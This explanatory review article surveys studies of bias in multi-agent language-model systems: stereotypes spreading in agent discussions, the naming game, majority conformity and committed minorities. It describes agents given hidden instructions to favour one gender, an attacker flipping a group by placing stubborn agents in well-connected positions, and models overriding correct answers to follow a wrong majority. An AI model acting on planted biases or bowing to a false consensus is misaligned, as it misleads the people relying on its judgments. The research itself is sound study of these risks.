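The 70% is an emergence rate, the share of discussions in which a stereotyped answer first appears in a given round. A discussion counts if none of the four agents chose a stereotype at first and one does so after reading the others' answers.

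The 80% is a propagation rate, which is the share of agents that switched to a stereotyped answer in a given round, among those that could still switch to one someone had already given. It is not the share of all agents that ended up with a stereotyped answer.

The threefold figure is an amplification rate, the number of agents giving stereotyped answers in a round divided by the number who gave them before the discussion. If one of four agents gives a stereotyped answer at first and all four do at the end, the rate is 4. If two do at first, the rate cannot exceed 2. High rates are therefore easiest to reach when few agents are biased at first.

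That makes the threefold figure hard to interpret. It comes from discussions in which agents running Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, competed on behalf of social groups. When this model answered the same kind of question alone, it chose a stereotype about 64% of the time, and a share that high cannot triple. Either the agents started their discussions with far fewer stereotyped answers, or the threefold figure gives extra weight to discussions that began with few.

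The agents' instructions mattered more than discussion itself. In some versions, each agent represented one of the two social groups in the question. When GPT-4.1-mini played a representative alone, it avoided stereotypes on 86.4% of the questions in one benchmark. When four representatives cooperated, 84.3% of discussions ended without any stereotyped answer. When they competed, only 26.7% did. The competing agents were instructed to argue for their own group's answer, which few organisations would want from agents that assess loans or job applications.

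Without group identities, the cooperating agents and a single agent both scored 93.1%. The group faced a stricter test, because a discussion fails if even one of its four agents ends with a stereotype. When agents without identities competed, the score fell to 86.5%.

With the GPT and Llama models that Nguyen and colleagues examined most closely, cooperating agents introduced fewer stereotypes than competing agents, but the stereotypes they did introduce spread more easily. Competing agents defended their own answers, so they were less likely to adopt another agent's.

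Nguyen and colleagues also varied which agents could read each other's messages in discussions among five cooperating representatives. When every agent could read all the others, 81.8% of discussions with GPT-4o-mini ended free of stereotypes, compared with 86.9% in a chain where agents read only their neighbours. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 70.7% and 83.9%. This is more direct evidence against dense communication than Li and colleagues' networks provide, because the agents' roles stayed the same.

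### More biased than whom?

Whether a group appears to amplify or reduce a bias can depend on what it is compared with. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 groups of three different models. Twelve groups predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether bank customers were a high credit risk. The agents discussed each person for up to five rounds, stopping when they agreed. The researchers then measured whether the predictions were equally good for men and women.

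The gap between accuracy for men and accuracy for women was larger when the members worked together in one group, and smaller in another. In the first group, the gap was 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when the members worked alone and over 13 points when they worked together. In the second, it was 9.5 to 10.9 points alone and 9.2 or 7.7 together, depending on the form of discussion. Such differences are small for a test on 488 people. If half of them were women, about five predictions would be enough to change the accuracy for women by two points.

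Groups typically did slightly better than a member working alone, with a median accuracy gap about 3% smaller for income and 8% smaller for credit risk. But Madigan and colleagues also found rare cases in which a group multiplied a member's bias by about ten.

One of these cases is less dramatic when the group is compared with all of its members. It concerns precision, the share of people predicted to earn over $50,000 who really do. Precision differed between men and women by 2.3 points for Grok 4 alone and by 25.6 points for its group, about eleven times as much. But the other two members had gaps of 15.3 points (GPT-4.1) and 27.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4), so the group was slightly less biased than its most biased member. The discussion moved the result away from Grok 4's and towards the others'. A bank that replaced Grok 4 with this group would still have a serious problem.

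*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies bias that is planted deliberately. Agents predicted which students would fail a course, and some had hidden instructions to favour one gender in borderline cases. The paper's measure of the effect, "Favor Bias Strength", adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If an instruction to favour women lowers their rate from 30% to 20% and raises the rate for men from 30% to 35%, the strength is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

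The largest system Wu and colleagues tested had three agents. One explained patterns in the data, one made predictions, and a judge settled disagreements between the predicting agent and a conventional statistical model, which had no hidden instruction. With Gemini 3, giving one agent at a time a hidden instruction to favour women had effects of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, a total of 0.188. Giving all three the instruction at once had an effect of 0.366, almost twice that total. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction between agents makes their combined bias larger than the sum of their separate biases. They report similar patterns in other models, but their figures for mathematics students do not support this conclusion.

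| Model | Predictor working alone | Three separate effects added up | All three agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

With three of the five models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. With every model except GPT-5.4, the full system with three biased agents was less biased than one biased predictor alone. The test covered only about 79 students, so small differences mean little. But the models are from late 2025 and 2026, and the larger differences show that adding agents can weaken a planted bias even when every agent has it.

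### When a bias grows and when it shrinks

An important difference between these systems is whether the decision uses any input that the agents' messages cannot influence. In Wu and colleagues' largest system, the statistical model had learned from the records of other students and never read the agents' messages. When it and the predicting agent agreed on pass or fail, the system used the statistical model's estimate. When only the predicting agent had the hidden instruction, the effect was 74% smaller on average than in a system with only the explaining and predicting agents. The protection weakened when the judge was biased too, because the judge decided the cases where the statistical model and the predicting agent disagreed. In Li and colleagues' chains, by contrast, the later agents had only the original file and one another's reasons.

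It also seems to help when agents form their judgments before they see anyone else's. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied AI judges that pick the better of two answers to a question. A good judge should reach the same verdict if the answers swap places, if one becomes longer without becoming better, or if the prompt claims that most people prefer one. Ma and colleagues measured how often the verdict stayed the same after such a change. They also counted it as a bias if a judge changed its verdict after being told to think the problem through first, although thinking should sometimes change a verdict.

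After one round of debate between a judge and a critic, the share of unchanged verdicts fell by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the type of change. For DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 82% to about 72% when the answers swapped places. In a second arrangement, up to four models judged independently, then another model read their judgments and decided. The share fell by only 1.4 points on average there, and swapping the answers reduced it no more than it did for a single judge.

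Part of this contrast may arise because the critic was told to look for faults and encouraged to disagree, which may have made the judge's verdicts less stable without making them lean more in any direction. Counting changed verdicts can't distinguish instability from stronger bias. Madigan and colleagues also tried discussions in which the agents first wrote independent drafts. In the three groups they describe in detail, this narrowed the gender gap in one and widened it in two. Independent first judgments probably help most when the agents don't debate them afterward.

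How bias changes in a group also depends on the members' own biases. If they lean in different directions, discussion can pull the most biased member back towards the others. A critic that doesn't share the judge's bias can also reduce it. Ma and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a critic they had modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. After three rounds, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same when the order changed, compared with 79% when it judged alone and 65% when it debated with a copy of itself. If the members lean the same way, as copies of one model usually do, each one's response can confirm the others' preferences. Wu and colleagues found similarly that instructions had more effect when they matched a pattern in the data. Among the mathematics students, where girls passed more often, instructions to favour girls had a mean effect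 of 0.246 on a lone predictor, compared with 0.095 for instructions to favour boys.

None of this yet lets anyone predict what a particular group will do. Madigan, in a summary for the fraud-prevention company Featurespace, recommends testing the whole group, because testing its members separately does not show how biased the group will be. The test should compare the group with each member and with the best single alternative, since whether the group looks harmful can depend on the comparison.

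When bias does grow, much of the growth tends to come early. In Nguyen and colleagues' discussions, new stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first round. In Ma and colleagues' debates, bias rose in the first round, and later rounds neither added much nor reversed the increase. Cutting a discussion from four rounds to one would therefore save money but leave most of the bias in place.

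## Can a group acquire a bias that none of its members has?

A group of identical agents can settle on the same one of two equally good options almost every time, even when each agent alone is about equally likely to start with either. Researchers found this in a simple word-matching game. But the agents were less neutral than their first choices suggested, because they reacted differently to the two words once they had some experience of the game.

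### The naming game

The computer scientist Luc Steels devised the naming game in the 1990s to study how a population can come to share a vocabulary. In the version for language models, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ.

Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, with the words both players chose and the points they got. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentions a group, so an agent has no incentive to agree with anyone except its current partner. The program also shuffles each agent's word list every time, which keeps agents from matching simply by choosing the first word.

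Unlike the agents in Li and colleagues' chains, which read one another's reasons, the agents here exchange only single words, and no word is wrong. Their only aim is to match, so adopting a partner's word is sensible, but that doesn't explain which word wins. If two words are equally good and the agents have no preference, each word should win about half the runs.

### Lopsided outcomes from neutral agents

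In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of one model play this game. With ten letters to choose from, groups of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, although no agent led them. Three of the models did so by the 15th round, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

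With the whole alphabet, the result was easy to predict. Agents without any history overwhelmingly chose A, and the groups settled on A.

The surprising results came from a list of two letters, Q and M. Agents without a history chose M between 48.7% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the model, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result is weak evidence, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

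M won every run with the Llama 3 agents, even though they chose it slightly less than half the time at first (2,435 times out of 5,000). This makes it unlikely that M won because of a small initial preference that the test failed to detect. In the standard mathematical version of the game, even a slight preference is enough to decide the outcome if every agent shares it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues examined the first few choices of Llama 3.1 agents to find the source of the preference. An agent repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Neither habit favors one letter over the other, and the second choices were still evenly split.

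The third choices favored M. Agents that had failed to match their first partner, switched letters, and failed again moved to M 85% of the time if their latest partner had said M, but moved to Q only 45% of the time if that partner had said Q. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the share of M rose to 56%. From then on, agents that said M met more partners who also said M, which gave them more reason to keep saying it.

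The agents were neutral only in their first choices. They responded differently to two histories that mirrored each other, which is also a bias of the individual agent. Asking an agent once, with no history, can't reveal this bias.

It is unclear why the model treats the letters differently. The later training that teaches models to follow instructions doesn't seem to be responsible. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave two random strings to a version of Llama 3.1 without that training. It had almost no preference at first, but after a single encounter it chose one of them, hsa1P6, 63% of the time.

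### Biases amplified, created and reversed

Three of the same researchers and a physicist then varied group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of words that have social meaning, such as "man" and "woman" or "Black" and "White".

Running a language model for every choice would have cost too much in large groups, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose either word with each possible memory, then simulated agents that drew their words from these probabilities. Each encounter can go four ways, because each of the two agents says one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five encounters therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. According to Quadir, who summarised the work for City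 St George's, University of London, the simulated groups ranged from two agents to a million.

The shortcut of using recorded probabilities in place of live answers seems sound. The two differed by a statistically significant amount for four of the 64 memories tested, about as many as chance would produce. In the three cases the researchers checked, live groups also gave results close to the simulated ones.

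In groups of 24, interaction had three different effects:

| Effect | Word pair | An agent's first choice | The group's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | American, Mexican | Leans towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more often |
| Bias from neutrality | White, African | No preference | "African" |
| Reversal | straight, gay | Leans towards "straight" | "gay" |

These examples hold for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, though Llama's groups were much more one-sided. In the standard mathematical game, agents with a fixed preference produce only amplification. The other two effects depend on how the models respond to the contents of their memory.

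They also depend on the model. For "her" and "his", agents of all four models began with nearly the same preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Flint and colleagues measured how an arbitrary preference becomes a convention, and their results are not evidence of prejudice. They chose the words because earlier research had linked them to bias in language models, but the game removes the context in which such bias could hurt anyone. A group that settles on "gay" has chosen a label to match on, which does not show how its agents would treat a gay applicant.

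The size of the group made a large difference. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African", a pair on which its agents had no initial preference:

| Agents in the group | Share of runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Outcomes became more predictable in larger groups for every model and word pair. The group size needed for the same word to win every time ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White"). Large groups never agreed in two cases, when Llama agents chose between "old" and "young" and when they chose between "less" and "more".

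Group size can even change the direction of the bias. Llama groups switched from "straight" to "gay" only when they had at least six agents, so a test with five agents would be misleading about how fifty would behave.

### Why chance decides in small groups

To explain this pattern, Flint and colleagues describe an infinitely large group in which any agent can meet any other. Physicists call this a mean-field model, because each agent in effect meets the average of the whole population. It consists of one equation for every possible memory k:

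dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents that have memory k, and the left-hand side is the rate at which this share changes. The first term on the right, −xₖ, accounts for the agents that lose memory k. Every encounter changes what an agent remembers, so an agent with memory k loses it at its next encounter. Each agent has one encounter per unit of time on average.

The double sum counts the agents that arrive at memory k. If the program picks two agents at random, xᵢxⱼ is the probability that the first has memory i and the second has memory j. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then ends up with memory k. The sum runs over all pairs of memories, including pairs that return an agent to its previous memory.

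The values of Pₖ(i, j) follow from the recorded probabilities. Suppose an agent with memory i says "her" 80% of the time, and one with memory j says it 50% of the time. Both say "her" in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of their encounters. When that happens, the first agent adds a match on "her" to its memory and, if the memory is full, drops its oldest encounter.

A group stops changing when, for each possible memory, as many agents acquire it as lose it. This usually means that every agent remembers only the same word and keeps repeating it. With two words to choose from, there are two such states, one for each word. A state is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents stray, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

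The preprint of the same title, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), gives each case a number that is negative if the state is stable and positive if it is unstable. For Llama, the number is 0.255 for agreement on "straight" and −0.060 for agreement on "gay". A few stray agents are therefore enough to start a drift away from "straight", so a large Llama group cannot stay with it.

In groups of GPT-4o agents, by contrast, agreement on "White" (−0.616) and agreement on "African" (−0.918) are both stable, so a group that had reached either would stay there. Where a group ends up depends on where it starts. The set of starting points that lead to a given state is called its basin of attraction. A large group of GPT-4o agents with empty memories starts in the basin of attraction for "African".

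The equation contains no randomness, but real groups do. In a small group, a few chance choices early on can carry the whole group across the ridge. As an invented example, suppose word A wins if at least 45% of the agents choose it first, and each agent makes its first choice by tossing a coin. On average, 50% choose A, which is enough for it to win. But in a group of 10, four or fewer agents choose A in 38% of runs, and the other word wins. With 100 agents, A falls short in about 14% of runs, and with 1,000, in fewer than one run in a thousand.

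This also explains why Llama's preference reverses. In a very small group, the word that gets ahead early tends to win, and Llama agents more often start with "straight". In a larger group, early luck averages out, and there is time for the way agents respond to their memories to shift the group towards "gay".

"Convention" is perhaps the wrong word for what large groups settle on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a pattern should count as a norm only if similar groups under similar conditions can arrive at different ones, as countries have with the side of the road they drive on. A stable alternative does not count if no group ever reaches it. GPT-4o groups of three meet this condition because either word can win, but groups of a thousand don't. The larger groups' choice is in effect a property of the model, so running the group again would not provide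 a second opinion. If many organisations deployed large groups of the same model with the same prompt, the groups would all tend to make the same arbitrary choice.

Testing single agents can reveal such outcomes, at least in the game, although Quadir writes that no amount of it would. Flint and colleagues made their predictions by recording how single agents responded with every possible memory. The usual test fails because it looks only at an agent's first answer. On a real task, though, an agent may have read thousands of pages of messages, and nobody can list all the histories it might have, so testing whole groups of different sizes is more practical.

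### How few agents can overturn a convention?

A few agents can sometimes overturn a choice that their group has already agreed on. Flint Ashery and colleagues began with groups in which all the agents remembered only Q or all remembered only M. They then made some agents "committed", meaning that these agents always said the other letter, whatever their partners did. The table shows how many committed agents it took before the rest of the group adopted their letter.

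| Model | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The required share of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, so it was not always a minority. In a well-known experiment with people, it was about 25%. With three of the four models, M was harder to replace than Q, as one would expect since M usually won in the first place. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The figures are rough because they come from three to ten runs per condition.

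Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents with the probabilities recorded for the eleven word pairs. When any agent could meet any other, replacing the word that groups preferred typically took 16.6% of GPT-4o agents, and replacing the less preferred word took 10.2%. For Llama, the figures were 23.7% and 0.2%. In some Llama groups, fewer than 35 of the 10,000 agents were enough to replace the less preferred word.

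An agent's position can matter more than the number of its allies. Passaro and colleagues also built networks in which a few agents had many partners and most had few. The median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. An attacker can therefore use agents that keep repeating themselves in well-connected positions, without hacking or false information.

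Which agents could meet rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "tall" won nearly every run when any two agents could meet, but "short" won at least 94.5% of runs when each agent had only four partners.

### Are the models just repeating what they have read?

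The naming game has a large scientific literature, which is probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) therefore object, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, that the agents' agreement may not have emerged from their interaction. "Data leakage" here means that the training data already contained the result an experiment is supposed to discover.

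To test this, they showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science, what a player should do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful word. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would end up with the same word. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the words would not help, because models could still recognise the game from its structure. They would be more convinced by a completely new game, or perhaps by methods that examine what happens inside a model.

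They also consider it trivial that an agent picks a word again after a match. In the original program, a match makes both agents discard their other words, which by itself makes later matches on that word more likely.

In their *Reply* to the critique, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer the technical complaint by noting that discarding words is a standard part of the game and doesn't guarantee agreement across a group. Different pairs first match on different words, and if each pair stuck to its own, the group would never agree. The later study with eleven word pairs is a better answer, because its simulated agents only add the newest encounter to their memory and drop the oldest, and their groups still agree and show collective bias.

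On data leakage, the *Reply* reports that every model questioned said it was playing against a single opponent. If that is right, the models are unlikely to have been reproducing what they had read about whole populations. This argument depends on the accuracy of the models' answers about themselves. The critics' own test has the same weakness, because a model may recognise a game when asked about it but not use that knowledge when playing.

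Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that committed minorities could not have succeeded if the agents had been following a script. This argument is less convincing, because an agent that adopts whatever its recent partners have said would also adopt a committed minority's word. It could have learned that habit from published studies. The Llama 3.1 groups that switched from Q to M on their own are harder to explain as learned behavior, because the textbook advice is to stay with a word that works.

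The collective bias itself is the best evidence against the objection. According to published theory, equally good words should win equally often. A model reciting this theory would produce even splits, but M won all 40 runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found lopsided outcomes with pairs of random six-character strings, and a model could not have learned from earlier experiments which of those to prefer.

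Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve other models in a naming game with ten names. At first, all the agents saw the names in the same order, and they seemed to agree without negotiating because they shared a preference among the names. When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement reliably, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Part of what looks like a convention can therefore be a side effect of how a prompt lists the options. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already ruled this out by shuffling the list.

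Barrie and Törnberg are right that these experiments can't show that AI agents develop conventions for the same reasons as people. Their objection is much weaker against the finding that groups favour particular words. It also makes little difference to someone who has to rely on a group's choice whether the agents' habits came from training text about games or about something else.

### From word games to real decisions

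The main study covers only two words at a time and groups of copies of a single model, using models from 2024 or early 2025. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits by mixing large, medium and small models in groups of 24, with families as recent as GPT-5 and Claude 5. Each model's agents started with a memory full of a meaningless label unique to that model, and there was no reward for matching. In all seven families, the groups adopted the strongest model's label most often. Four families were also tested in groups split equally between a large model, such as Claude Opus, and one smaller model from the same family. The large model's label won between 67% and 83% of those runs.

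Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models change their position less because they adhere more closely to whatever dominates their memory. No label was better than another, so the stronger models prevailed without having any information the others lacked. Mixing models may therefore replace one arbitrary preference with another. Influence was more equal among three models of similar size from different families, which prevailed in 39%, 36% and 25% of runs.

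Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also affect how quickly a group agrees. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of 150 agents in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. In their version of the game, a listener keeps a list of words and answers yes or no to each word it hears. Groups of Mistral agents agreed quickly at every temperature. Phi-3 agents agreed sooner when their answers were more random, and at the lowest temperature they were still using about seven words after 90,000 encounters.

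The main limitation is that the bias exists only within the game, and Flint and colleagues don't claim that either word is better. Agents that recommend suppliers or assess grant applications can compare prices, deadlines and evidence of need, and they usually exchange more than one word. In an extra experiment, Flint and colleagues let agents add a short justification to each choice. Neutral agents still produced biased groups, and the bias still grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether preferences also reverse. Because the agents had no facts that favoured either word, the naming game can't show how strong the evidence for one option must be to outweigh a group's habitual choice of another.

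## Why do agents follow one another?

In most of the naming-game experiments, agents earned points for matching. Agents also follow one another when they gain nothing by it, and even when the others are plainly wrong. This can happen in at least three ways. An agent may yield to a majority it can see. A few agents that never change their position may lead the others to adopt it. Or a group may stop trying alternatives too early because all its members learn from the same first results.

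### Yielding to a visible majority

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted Asch's line-judging experiment for AI models in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*. They showed 12 openly available models a reference line, colour or box of dots and asked which of two others matched it. They kept only images that a model always judged correctly on its own, then added wrong answers from up to ten made-up "participants" to the prompt.

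In people, the effect of a wrong majority levels off after three or four companions, with errors in 30 to 40% of cases. In most of the models, the effect kept growing as the researchers added participants, and some models eventually agreed with the wrong majority almost every time. Dissent greatly reduced conformity in both people and models. A single ally cut conformity to about 5.5% in Asch's work, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Qwen2.5 32B, one of the models Bellina and colleagues tested, conformed much less when a fifth of the participants answered correctly, and hardly at all when half did.

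Models conformed more when the images were harder. Those that strongly favoured the right answer when alone were not consistently better at sticking to it in a group. Most models also conformed more when told in the prompt that the other participants would see their answer. Deutsch and Gerard would have called this normative influence, although a model trained on human writing may reproduce the pattern without anything like a wish for approval.

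The models conformed less when the prompt described the participants as "chatbots" than when it called them "scientists" or "judges", so agents may be harder to sway when they are told that the other participants are also agents. But the models conformed more to members of their own group, by up to 60%, even when only an arbitrary letter defined the group. This matters for swarms because developers routinely tell agents that they belong to the same team.

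The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason before answering. Some models may also recognise Asch's experiment and act it out. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In those cases it stated the right answer and then overrode it to follow the group. Naming the experiment made no difference for two Llama models, so recognition cannot be the whole explanation. The effect also extends beyond older and smaller models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked leading models the same question many times and found that a made-up consensus shifted the distribution of their answers.

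A running total of others' choices can sway agents, just as a list of answers can. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, people chose among unknown songs, and some of them could see how often others had downloaded each one. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with large populations of agents that recommended songs, in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). When the agents could see the totals, small early leads grew into extreme, unpredictable wins that depended less and less on the songs' own appeal. Agents generally herded far more than people had, and their cascades were less likely to correct themselves.

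Such a total combines recommendations from agents that judged the song itself with recommendations from agents that mostly relied on the total so far. The next agent can't tell them apart, so it may endorse a song, or a conclusion, that few of its supporters checked.

Something similar seems to happen in expert work. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a related test, nine AI adjudicators unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human ones. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had used them to make the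 decisions.

### How a majority can hold a group against its own preference

Agents usually have their own preferences, which may conflict with the majority's position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured both influences in nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5. They used 100 pairs of opposing positions, from "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration" to "cats" and "dogs". In groups of 50 copies of one model, a program repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the current positions of all the others and asked which it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and saw no arguments.

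If A and B are the two positions, the state of the group is m = (N_A − N_B)/N, which runs from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). The probability that the agent picks A closely follows

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly the agent follows the others. Its own lean, h, is positive if it favours A. Because h is added to m, a lean of 0.2 towards A exactly offsets a majority of 60 to 40 for B.

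With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, an agent in an evenly split group picks A 69% of the time, and the group will normally drift to A. But if 45 of the 50 agents start on B, m is −0.8 and the next agent picks A only 8% of the time. The group then settles with about 47 agents on B, although every one of them leans towards A. Random choices will eventually move the group away from B, but in a large group that can take extremely long. Physicists call such a state metastable, and they have used the same equation for decades to describe magnets.

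A majority can trap a group in this way only if β is above 1 and the lean is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so with a lean of 0.3 the group in the example would return to A. De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side they liked less, and it correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the danger zone for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

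One of these pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Gemma groups that started evenly split always moved to gender self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups stayed there, and when 90% did, nearly all groups stayed. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups ended up on renewable energy from any starting point.

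De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "collective misalignment", a term that suggests more danger than they measured. It covers any position that a group's members would not otherwise have favoured, even a harmless one such as a preference for dogs. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, writes that early interactions created the starting majority, but in the Gemma example the researchers put it there. In a working swarm, it could come from a shared error, a misleading document or an attacker.

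The agents could see only one another's positions, so the experiment cannot show how well the trap would persist if they also had facts and arguments. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies a setting closer to real use. Small individual biases also grew into a biased consensus in its debates, and the same pattern appeared in investment decisions and among AI judges. Mixing different agents weakened the effect.

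### What happened with 1,000 agents

The widely reported runs with 1,000 agents come from an earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). It gave agents two arbitrary options and no reason to prefer either. Groups of 50 agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, but never with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku.

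For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, but a larger group needs a stronger force to reach agreement, roughly half the natural logarithm of its size. Agreement therefore became very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In the naming game, larger groups settled more predictably, but there an agent met one partner at a time, while here it had to take in the whole list.

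The evidence at the largest group size is thin, because the preprint reports only one complete run with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also coordinate at that size, but in the preprint this is an inference from the strength of the model's majority force. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

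More capable models seem to conform more in some settings and less in others. Stronger models stayed in agreement in larger groups because they followed the majority more closely, and De Marzo and colleagues expect the same tendency to put more opinions at risk of the trap. In the visual tests, larger models conformed less on easy images, but not on images near the limit of their ability.

### A few agents that never move

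A small group can also move a large one by refusing to change, as the committed agents did in the naming game. Sociologists have long used a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen to study this. It treats an opinion as a number and updates it each round:

xᵢ(k + 1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(k).

Here xᵢ(k) is person i's opinion in round k, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. The weights wᵢⱼ measure how much attention person i gives to each other person j, and they add up to 1. The parameter λᵢ measures how firmly person i holds on to their starting opinion, from 0 (they adopt the weighted average of the others' opinions) to 1 (they never change their opinion).

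For example, five people might rate a proposal from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). One has λ = 1 and stays at +2. The other four start at 0 with λ = 0.5 and give everyone else's rating equal weight. In the first round, each of the four hears an average of (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and moves halfway, to 0.25. In the next round they reach about 0.34, and they level off at 0.4. If the four had λ = 0, they would keep moving until they were all at +2. How far one stubborn person can pull the group therefore depends heavily on whether the others hold on to their own first view at all.

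*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) compared this formula with groups of 50 Llama 3.2 agents. Up to ten agents stayed at +2, and the rest started at −1, 0 or 1. In each of ten rounds, these neutral agents read everybody's position and reasons and could move by one step. The table shows how far they had moved towards +2 on average by the end.

| Fixed agents | Formula | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration | Climate action |
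|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

With ten fixed agents, the neutral agents ended up close to the extreme on three of the four topics. But on those topics they also drifted a good way in the same direction without any fixed agents, so part of the movement came from the model's own bias. The effect of the fixed agents is clearest on AI safety rules, where the neutral agents didn't shift without them.

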